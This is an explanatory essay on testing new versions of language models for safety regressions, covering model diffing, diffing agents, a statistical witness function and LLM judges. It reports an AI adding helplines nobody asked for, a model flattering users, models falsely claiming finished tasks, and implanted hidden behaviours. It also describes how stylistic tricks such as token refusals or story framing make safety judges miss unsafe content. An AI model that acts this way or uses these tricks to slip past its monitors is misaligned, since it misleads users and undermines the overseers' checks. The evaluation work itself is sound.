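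The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a dense vector into a few features. A separate "reader" model processes each prompt and response, and the autoencoder records which features are active. The method selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two models, and a language model turns them into hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues include the prompt because the meaning of a response such as "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

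They then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, using a judge that was not told which model was named in the hypothesis. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge rated one response as showing more of the behaviour than the other. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which that response came from the model named in the hypothesis.

#### A harmful change that was easy to find

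One test used a Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning also made the model give harmful advice on other subjects. Both methods found the problem. The language-model method's hypothesis, that the fine-tuned model gives "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice, had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%.

The frequency is low because the judge saw the difference on only 17 of the 500 prompts, but it picked the fine-tuned model every time. If the judge had been equally likely to pick either model each time, the chance of that would be about one in 131,000. Even with a correction for testing 40 hypotheses, the p-value would be about 0.0003.

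Earlier work combined a hypothesis's frequency and accuracy into a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues object that this gives the same score, 0.1, to a hypothesis with 10% frequency and 100% accuracy as to one with 100% frequency and 55% accuracy. The witness for worsening, g, mixes the density of prompts with the local rate of change in the same way.

#### Tables, headings and a missed assumption

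Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. Both methods detected that the preview used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses containing them had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share containing equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Nobody had documented these changes, but they have little to do with safety, and the automatic raters gave the hypothesis about tables the lowest possible score for interest.

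The hypotheses were also less accurate than in the tests of fine-tuned models, averaging 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the autoencoder, compared with at least 87%. A third approach, which picked out the tokens on which the two versions disagreed most, measured by KL divergence, again found mostly formatting and small differences in wording. Someone reading through such findings could easily miss a safety regression in an ordinary update.

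Both main methods missed the hidden behaviour of a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. They did detect real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and more repetition. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption. They drew 200 responses to each of those prompts from both models, and the assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of either model's responses, with no significant difference between the models. But the trained model did make the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding.

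The prompts were therefore the main problem, and a witness function computed from the same responses would have failed too. The judge was also inconsistent. It labelled one travel article as assuming a female reader but not another, although both used the phrase "especially for women" in nearly the same advice.

### Agents that write their own prompts

A search that chooses new prompts as it goes can find behaviours that a fixed set of prompts might miss. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built "diffing agents" to do this in 2026. Each agent starts from a simple prompt and has up to ten turns to question both models, with up to five samples at a time from each. It then reports either one difference or none. The team instructs the agent to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to look for prompts that contradict its hypothesis.

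The team ran the agent from 50 starting prompts for each pair of models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the three most interesting findings. Many were harmless, such as a habit of naming the heroes of short stories "Elias Thorne". Two concerned safety:

- When it refused requests about weapons or severe violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline that nobody had asked for. Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm.
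- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused all the unsafe requests with a stock phrase. Its successor, 2.5 Flash-Lite, sometimes complied, and when it did refuse, it explained why and offered safe alternatives.

The second finding includes a possible safety regression, which the agent found without a list of harmful prompts or an unsafe score. The team made only spot checks and reports no compliance rate, so confirming the regression would take a larger test.

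#### Finding what changed but not when

The team also gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, so they knew what difference the agent should find. In one case, the instruction was to reply in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. The agent reported that the model used French for English prompts under about 175 characters, which was close enough for full marks.

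Overall, the agents were much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger, although the team cautions that this may depend on the examples it chose. Rare triggers should be harder to find. For example, one instruction applied only to misspelled prompts, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained a spelling mistake, so an agent had to think of trying one itself. One agent given this task instead reported an irrelevant difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

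Comparing two models usually worked better than auditing one alone for finding subtle changes, such as answers that were 10% longer or code with different indentation. When the two models were identical, the agents rarely reported a difference. But an agent that chooses its own prompts and decides when to stop can't guarantee a fixed false-positive rate, even though its instructions mention a 5% significance level. The team expects there would be fewer false alarms if a second agent checked each finding.

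The agents also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender, even though they could have asked about wedding clothes. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model, whose training had caused other differences that were easier to notice. That may be a fair defence, but a real update also changes many things at once, so a release team needs to find the dangerous change among the obvious ones.

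### Comparing the models' internals

A developer has the weights of both versions and can look for changes that have not yet appeared in any response. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the first five tokens of random texts before and after fine-tuning. Translating the average difference into words often reveals the subject of the training. An agent with this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

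These figures come from 33 models trained on very narrow data, such as false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the traces disappeared. A normal update also uses varied data, so it will probably leave fainter traces.

Another internal method uses a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models together and shows which features belong to only one. In the preliminary study *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these exclusive features tend to activate on many texts and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends the method as a first step that needs "rigorous validation" by other means.

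For very rare behaviours, an analyst can exaggerate the difference between the two versions' token probabilities and sample from the result. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* uses this method to look for behaviours that are hard to find before release. Suppose the new version gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. One response per prompt will almost certainly miss it, so the witness function will not reveal it, but the exaggerated model may give that answer often enough for someone to notice. The team would then have to measure how often the new version itself gives it.

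*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses 56 models with implanted behaviours to test a related technique and another that analyses the change in the weights. The weight analysis worked much better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but barely helped on models trained on conversation transcripts. How well an internal method works may therefore depend on how the developer trained the update.

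### What each method offers

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness for worsening | Unsafe scores and an embedding of the prompts | A p-value and a value for every prompt | Behaviours with no score, and regressions that the embedding scatters |
| Flip prediction (Sheng and Lu) | Token probabilities or internal vectors | A ranking of prompts by risk | Flips on tasks or updates where the chosen signal fails |
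| Rewriting tests (Hossain and colleagues) | Labelled examples and rewriting rules | A change in pass rate for each rule | Changes that no rule covers |
| Diffing on fixed prompts (Kempf and colleagues) | Responses to the same prompts | Differences in words, with a frequency and an accuracy | Behaviours that the prompts don't bring out |
| Diffing agents (Google DeepMind) | The ability to question both models | Differences in words, often with a trigger | Rare triggers, and subtle changes among obvious ones |
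| Internal comparison | The weights of both versions | Clues to what the training changed | Changes that leave faint or confusing traces |

The main advantage of the witness function is that its sign-flip test keeps the false-positive rate at the chosen level even if the embedding is poor. Classifier two-sample tests and API audits can offer similar control, but they usually test for any change, whereas g is positive only where the unsafe score rose. The witness also gives every prompt a value, so a team can see how far a problem extends. It doesn't describe what the affected prompts have in common, and it works only for behaviours that someone has already chosen to score.

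Model diffing has roughly the opposite strengths. It can describe behaviour nobody thought to measure, but the search itself has no guaranteed error rate, and much of what it finds is harmless.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) is closer in aim to the witness function. It looks for groups of text on which one language model performs better than another, without relying on preset categories. But it compares how well the models predict text, so it would need a different measure to find safety regressions.

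### Having a language model describe the witness's prompts

The two approaches could work well together. In the bedtime-story example, Kempf and colleagues' language-model method groups differences between responses, so it might report that the new version gives instructions for crimes but not that the requests were bedtime stories. The witness function would pick out the stories, if the embedding kept them together, but would not describe what they have in common. A language model that read those prompts and both versions' responses could describe both the trigger and the change.

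Like a human reader, the language model should also get nearby prompts on which behaviour did not change. It also needs prompts from elsewhere for comparison, or it may describe something common to all harmful prompts. Even with both, it may miss key aspects of the pattern, as IntegrAI often did.

A language model can also write a plausible description of a random list. *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) recommends placebo controls to separate the effect of interest from the general drift that training causes. The analyst could run a similar check here by randomly swapping the two versions' scores within each prompt, recomputing the witness, and having the language model describe the prompts at the false peaks. If people find those descriptions as convincing as the descriptions of the original peaks,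 they should not trust either set.

The description also needs a test on new prompts. Suppose a team has 50 descriptions and divides its significance threshold of 0.05 equally among them, so each gets 0.001. If ten new prompts fit a description and the new version does worse on all ten, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 1/1,024, just below that threshold. If the description fits 3.4% of ordinary prompts, the team needs about 300 of them to find ten that fit. If it fits 0.2%, the team needs about 5,000, so writing suitable prompts will be quicker.

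The methods can also work in the other order. A diffing agent might report that a new version flatters its users, as the GPT-4o update did. The team could then write instructions for a judge to score flattery, collect fresh responses from both versions and use a witness function to find the prompts where flattery increased most.

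## How would a release test be run, step by step?

A release test built on the witness function could have eight steps. Each step draws on published work, but the procedure as a whole is still a proposal.

1. Choose the prompts and split them at random into a search half and a test half.
2. Collect several responses to every prompt from each version, using the same settings.
3. Have a judge give each response an unsafe score without telling it which version wrote the response.
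4. On the search half, use one fixed embedding model to compute the signed-score witness, g, which adds up the changes in score among similar prompts.
5. Turn the highest peaks of g into regions.
6. Test each region on the test half, with a threshold that allows for the number of regions.
7. Have people read the prompts and responses in the confirmed regions.
8. Decide whether to release, repair or restrict the new version.

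The team should write down every setting, including the rules for step 8, before it sees any of the new version's scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a precedent for the later steps. The company replayed internal coding sessions with GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. OpenAI then grouped the flagged sessions by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags, and the company could trace much of the difference between the versions to specific behaviours, such as treating existing work as the model's own.

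### Choosing the prompts

The prompt set should mix ordinary conversations, known harmful requests and any styles of prompt the team suspects. The team should not pick prompts because the old version did badly on them. Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 suggests how much that would distort the result. Of 454 exam questions that Llama 3 got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Of 187 that it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Part of the reason is that scores near either end of the scale have little room to move except toward the middle.

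A test set made of prompts the old version failed will make almost any update look like progress. OpenAI acknowledges a case of this in its report on GPT-6 Astra. Attacker models wrote the report's fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expected the past models to score lower.

If near-duplicate requests fall in both halves, the test half will partly repeat the search half. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, a study of refusals in four open models, removed near-duplicates before testing. A team that wants to keep paraphrases should put every wording of a request in the same half. It should also freeze the set. Hossain and colleagues store theirs with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later edit.

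### Sampling noise

Larsen gave the four models 876 harmful prompts and collected five responses at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts did not always get the same verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, a single response matched the majority verdict of all five 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 94.8% of the time. Cacioli estimates that three responses per question give a reliability of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means no sampling noise. Five responses per prompt seems a reasonable start, which means scoring 100,000 responses for 10,000 prompts and two versions.

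Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the noise in practice. Qwen 2.5 still gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the prompts. The variation probably comes from tiny rounding differences in the hardware's calculations.

Noise creates false regions because it is concentrated in certain topics. In Larsen's data, verdicts were unstable for 89% of the 112 prompts about copyright and for none of the 15 about self-harm. Suppose an unchanged model complies with each of those copyright prompts half the time. With one response per prompt, two runs will typically differ by seven or eight unsafe responses, which could produce a peak in g. Averaging five responses per prompt cuts the typical difference to about three.

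The team can find out how high such peaks get by dividing the old version's responses into two sets, pretending that one came from a new version, and running the whole procedure. Richter and colleagues compared each model with itself in much the same way. If the thresholds work as intended, no more than about one such run in 20 should confirm any region.

### Judge error

Judges also give different verdicts on identical responses. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and Larsen's judge returned mixed verdicts for nine of those prompts. Running the judge at temperature zero should reduce this inconsistency, and comparing the old version with itself will show how much remains.

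Consistent errors are harder to detect. Let the judge's sensitivity be the share of unsafe responses that it marks unsafe, and its specificity the share of safe responses that it marks safe. If the true unsafe rate is θ, then

measured rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, the measured change is the true change multiplied by J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, J is 0.75, so a 40-point regression is measured as 30 points. These errors make real regressions look smaller but do not create false ones.

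A false region appears when the judge's accuracy differs between the versions. Suppose 10% of each version's responses in a region are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of the old version's safe responses and 10% of the new version's, the measured unsafe rates are 10.8% for the old version and 18% for the new one. Collecting more responses would make the team more confident in this false rise of 7.2 points.

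*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences of this kind when judges graded exam answers. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when judging Gemma 3's answers but 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5's. A correction that assumed the judge was equally accurate for both models could rank the worse model higher with high confidence.

To check the judge, people label a random sample of each version's responses within the region, and the team uses those labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each version. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also estimates both quantities from human labels. If J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is low or clearly differs between the versions, the team should rely on the human labels for that region.

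### A judge that favours one version's style

Hiding from the judge which version wrote a response removes one source of bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a scale from 1 to 7. Sets labeled as the judge's own work scored about 0.4 points higher on average than sets labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually chosen them. The task didn't involve safety, but hiding the label takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

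The judge should come from a different model family than the versions being tested, because *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of a conflict of interest when a model evaluates versions of itself or of a close relative. A version's habits of phrasing can still mislead a judge from another family.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to 600 otherwise unchanged replies and checked whether eight judges changed their verdicts. A token refusal placed before a harmful reply turned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect unsafe content, was more vulnerable to a preface about a university course, which changed 12.3% of its verdicts.

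These errors were concentrated in certain topics. The token refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 46% of harmful replies about disinformation and on none of the 17 about malware. If the old version opened its harmful replies with a token refusal and the new version gave the same text without one, the judge would mark many of the disinformation replies as newly unsafe, and g would peak there although the content had not changed. If instead only the new version added token refusals, they could hide a real regression.

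Scoring each reply three times and taking the majority verdict hardly helps, since it only lowered the 19.9% to 18.2%. Comparing the old version with itself does not help either, because both sets of responses share a style.

Judges can miss more unsafe responses when those responses are written as stories. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in a storytelling style. The share of unsafe responses that went undetected rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. In the bedtime-story example, a judge may therefore miss the regression the test is meant to find if the new version answers with stories.

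A team can check for style bias in three ways:

- **Change the judge's instructions.** A prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content cut the effect of the token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%.
- **Transplant the style.** The team can add the new version's typical opening to the old version's responses in the region and score them again. If the opening adds no harmful content, any change in verdict is the judge's error. Zhou and colleagues spent less than $10 on their whole experiment, so this check is affordable.
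- **Remove the style.** *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that putting different models' responses into one common style reduces judges' preference for their own work. The rewriting could also soften harmful details, so people should compare some of the rewritten responses with the originals.

### From peaks to regions

The team first subtracts the average change from each prompt's score change, then computes g at each prompt in the search half, leaving out that prompt's own change. The prompt with the highest g becomes the centre of the first region, which contains every prompt whose cosine similarity to it exceeds a preset limit. The team sets those prompts aside and repeats the process until it has 20 regions, or until the remaining peaks are no higher than those from comparing the old version with itself.

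The same centres and limit then define the regions in the test half. The team can count the test prompts in each region before looking at their scores, because the prompts' positions contain no information about how the versions responded. If a region has too few prompts, the team can write more of that kind and send them to both versions.

### Confirming a region

The simplest confirmation is a sign test on the original score changes, without subtracting the average. A prompt counts as a loss if the new version's average unsafe score is higher than the old version's, and as a gain if it is lower. The team discards ties. If nothing has changed, each remaining prompt is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The one-sided p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of getting at least as many losses as the team observed.

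With 20 regions, the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20, which gives 0.0025. If a region with 30 test prompts has twelve losses and no gains, the p-value is 1/4,096, or 0.00024, so the team confirms the region. With twelve losses and one gain, the p-value is 14/8,192, or 0.0017, which is still below the threshold.

If there are no gains, the test needs at least nine losses to confirm a region. With 30 prompts, it will confirm the region about 91% of the time if each prompt has a 40% chance of being a loss, but only 13% of the time if that chance is 20%. A 3-point decline would produce about one loss (p = 0.5), so the team would miss it. To have an 85% chance of confirming a decline that small, the team would need about 400 test prompts in the region, and more if some prompts also improved by chance.

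The sign test treats a rise of 0.1 in the unsafe score the same as a rise of 1. A sign-flip test on the average change also takes the size of each change into account, but a few extreme scores can dominate the result, so the team should choose between the two tests in advance.

### Bonferroni or false-discovery rate?

Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false confirmation at or below 5%, but it can miss weaker regressions. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of confirmed regions that are false. The team ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its limit and confirms that region and every region with a smaller p-value.

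The table shows five of 20 invented regions. The other 15 have p-values above 0.05.

| Losses | Gains | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.00024 | 0.0025 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| 12 | 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0050 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0075 | Not confirmed | Confirmed |
| 7 | 0 | 0.0078 | 0.0100 | Not confirmed | Confirmed |
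| 10 | 2 | 0.0193 | 0.0125 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The second method confirms two more regions. The new version did worse on eight prompts in one and seven in the other, and better on none in either. The method's standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related, which is more plausible when no two regions share prompts. Neither method protects against a biased judge.

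A false alarm takes the team a few hours of reading, while a miss may harm users. Controlling the false-discovery rate therefore makes sense for choosing which regions people should read, and the Bonferroni correction makes sense for any rule that blocks a release automatically.

### Reading the prompts

People who read the responses can find scoring problems that no statistical correction would reveal. On OpenAI's difficult conversations, the share of responses about hate that did not break its policies fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 Thinking to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content, which its policies permit. The model's behaviour may have changed, but the change did not violate those policies.

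People who read the responses can also notice differences that a score doesn't measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed in line with Opus 4.8 in long conversations about harmful topics, but that Opus 5's answers in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than desirable. The readers, like the judge, should not know which version wrote each response.

### How large a regression should block a release?

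Statistical significance cannot show whether a decline is large enough to matter, because even a trivial decline becomes significant with enough prompts. A rule about the average is also inadequate, because it can miss individual changes. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of tests for video models, describes a revision to the testing software that changed 214 test labels but would still pass a rule that accuracy must not fall.

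Abbas and colleagues separate failures whose cost a developer can reasonably estimate, such as a mistaken refund, from severe ones, such as a dangerous clinical error. The developer can weigh failures with estimable costs against benefits. For severe failures, the developer sets a maximum probability, and no improvement elsewhere can compensate for exceeding it.

For the first kind, the expected number of extra failures is the useful measure. If a region accounts for one conversation in 10,000 and its unsafe rate rises by 40 points, users will receive about 40 more unsafe responses per million conversations. For severe failures, the cap should apply to the new version's own unsafe rate in the region, because a limit on the change alone would let a dangerous version pass if the old version was equally dangerous.

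*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing companies' AI agents, has the strictest requirement for passing. An agent must obey the safety rules in every scenario, each repeated three to five times. With 200 scenarios and five trials each, an agent that behaves safely in 99.9% of trials would have only a 37% chance of passing. The requirement therefore suits a short list of forbidden actions. On thousands of deliberately difficult prompts, every version would probably fail, including the one already in use.

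Developers accept some regressions. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse somewhat more readily, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

Once a region is confirmed, the developer can block the release, retrain the new version, or send prompts in that region to the old one, as Sheng and Lu tried with risky exam questions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends staged releases, in which an update first reaches a small share of traffic and the system automatically withdraws it if it crosses a preset limit. A staged release is reasonable for a mild regression, but a severe one would harm the first users.

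### When the test finds nothing

A region may have got much worse even if its change is not statistically significant. With one loss and no gains among 30 prompts, the p-value is 0.5, but the 95% upper limit on the true loss rate is about 15%. Even with no losses, the upper limit is about 9.5%. To show with the same confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 responses, the team would need about 3,000 independent responses without a failure.

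These limits apply only to the kind of prompts tested. Six days after publishing its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a similar warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

The distinction can matter for regulation. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer need not publish certain safety summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A non-significant result would be poor evidence that a model qualifies. A better test would start by assuming that the new version is worse by more than a stated margin, and require the data to rule that out. The betting test of Richter and colleagues also includes a tolerance, but it starts by assuming that any change is within it.

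### Tuning against the test

Once developers use the test prompts to guide a repair, those prompts no longer give an unbiased result. Suppose the new version responds unsafely 40% of the time to each of 30 prompts in a region, and the developers try 20 repairs that have no effect. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will on average appear to lower the unsafe rate to about 23%. Training on the prompts is worse, because the model may learn to refuse those 30 requests and still comply with others like them.

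The team should still keep the old failures. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds each repaired failure permanently to its test set and forbids dropping a failing case to make a release pass. These cases can show that a known fault has returned, but measuring how common similar faults are requires new prompts, preferably from a source that the people who made the repair never saw. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

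### Planting a regression

Before relying on the procedure, researchers should try it on a regression that they have created themselves:

1. Choose an open model with safety training and a theme, such as harmful requests phrased as bedtime stories.
2. Fine-tune one copy on ordinary examples, unsafe answers to the themed prompts, and refusals of the same requests in plain form. Fine-tune a control copy on the same material, but with refusals in place of the unsafe answers.
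3. Use separate prompts to check that the first copy got worse on the theme and not elsewhere.
4. Run the procedure on the original and each copy, with analysts who do not know the theme.
5. Repeat with other themes, larger and smaller regressions, and different random seeds.

Making a model less safe on only one theme will be harder than removing its safety training in general, which is what Richter and colleagues did. For instance, the Qwen model that researchers trained on risky financial advice also gave harmful advice on other subjects. If the third step shows that the damage has spread, the experiment no longer tests whether g can find a local regression. Giving the model a hidden instruction to comply only with requests for bedtime stories, similar to the instructions Google DeepMind gave its test models, would take less work but be less like a real update.

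The main result would be the recovery rate, the share of planted regressions for which at least one confirmed region consists mostly of prompts from the theme. Researchers should also record how much of the theme the region covers and whether readers can name the theme. Any fine-tuning can change behaviour, so regions confirmed in the control copy may be real differences. Comparing the original model with itself gives a cleaner count of false alarms.

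The test should compare the witness with two simpler methods that use the same scores. One tests the average change in each preset category. The other clusters the prompts by their embeddings and tests every cluster. Category averages should do best when the theme matches a category, and all three methods may fail when the embedding places prompts on the same theme far apart.

Clustering could be a strong alternative because it doesn't use the scores before testing, so it needs no search half. Suppose a theme has 40 prompts, with ten losses and no gains. If one of 50 clusters contains exactly those 40 prompts, its p-value is 0.00098, just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.001. The witness's test half would contain about five of the losses, giving a p-value of 0.03, and the witness would miss the regression. But if the cluster also contains 160 unrelated prompts with eight losses and 12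 gains, its p-value rises to 0.18. The witness might do better in that case by drawing a tighter region around the losses, if the test half has enough prompts from the theme.

With 50 planted models for each type of theme, researchers could measure a recovery rate of 80% to within about 11 percentage points. They would test every method on the same models, so they could also count the regressions that only the witness recovered and those that only clustering recovered.
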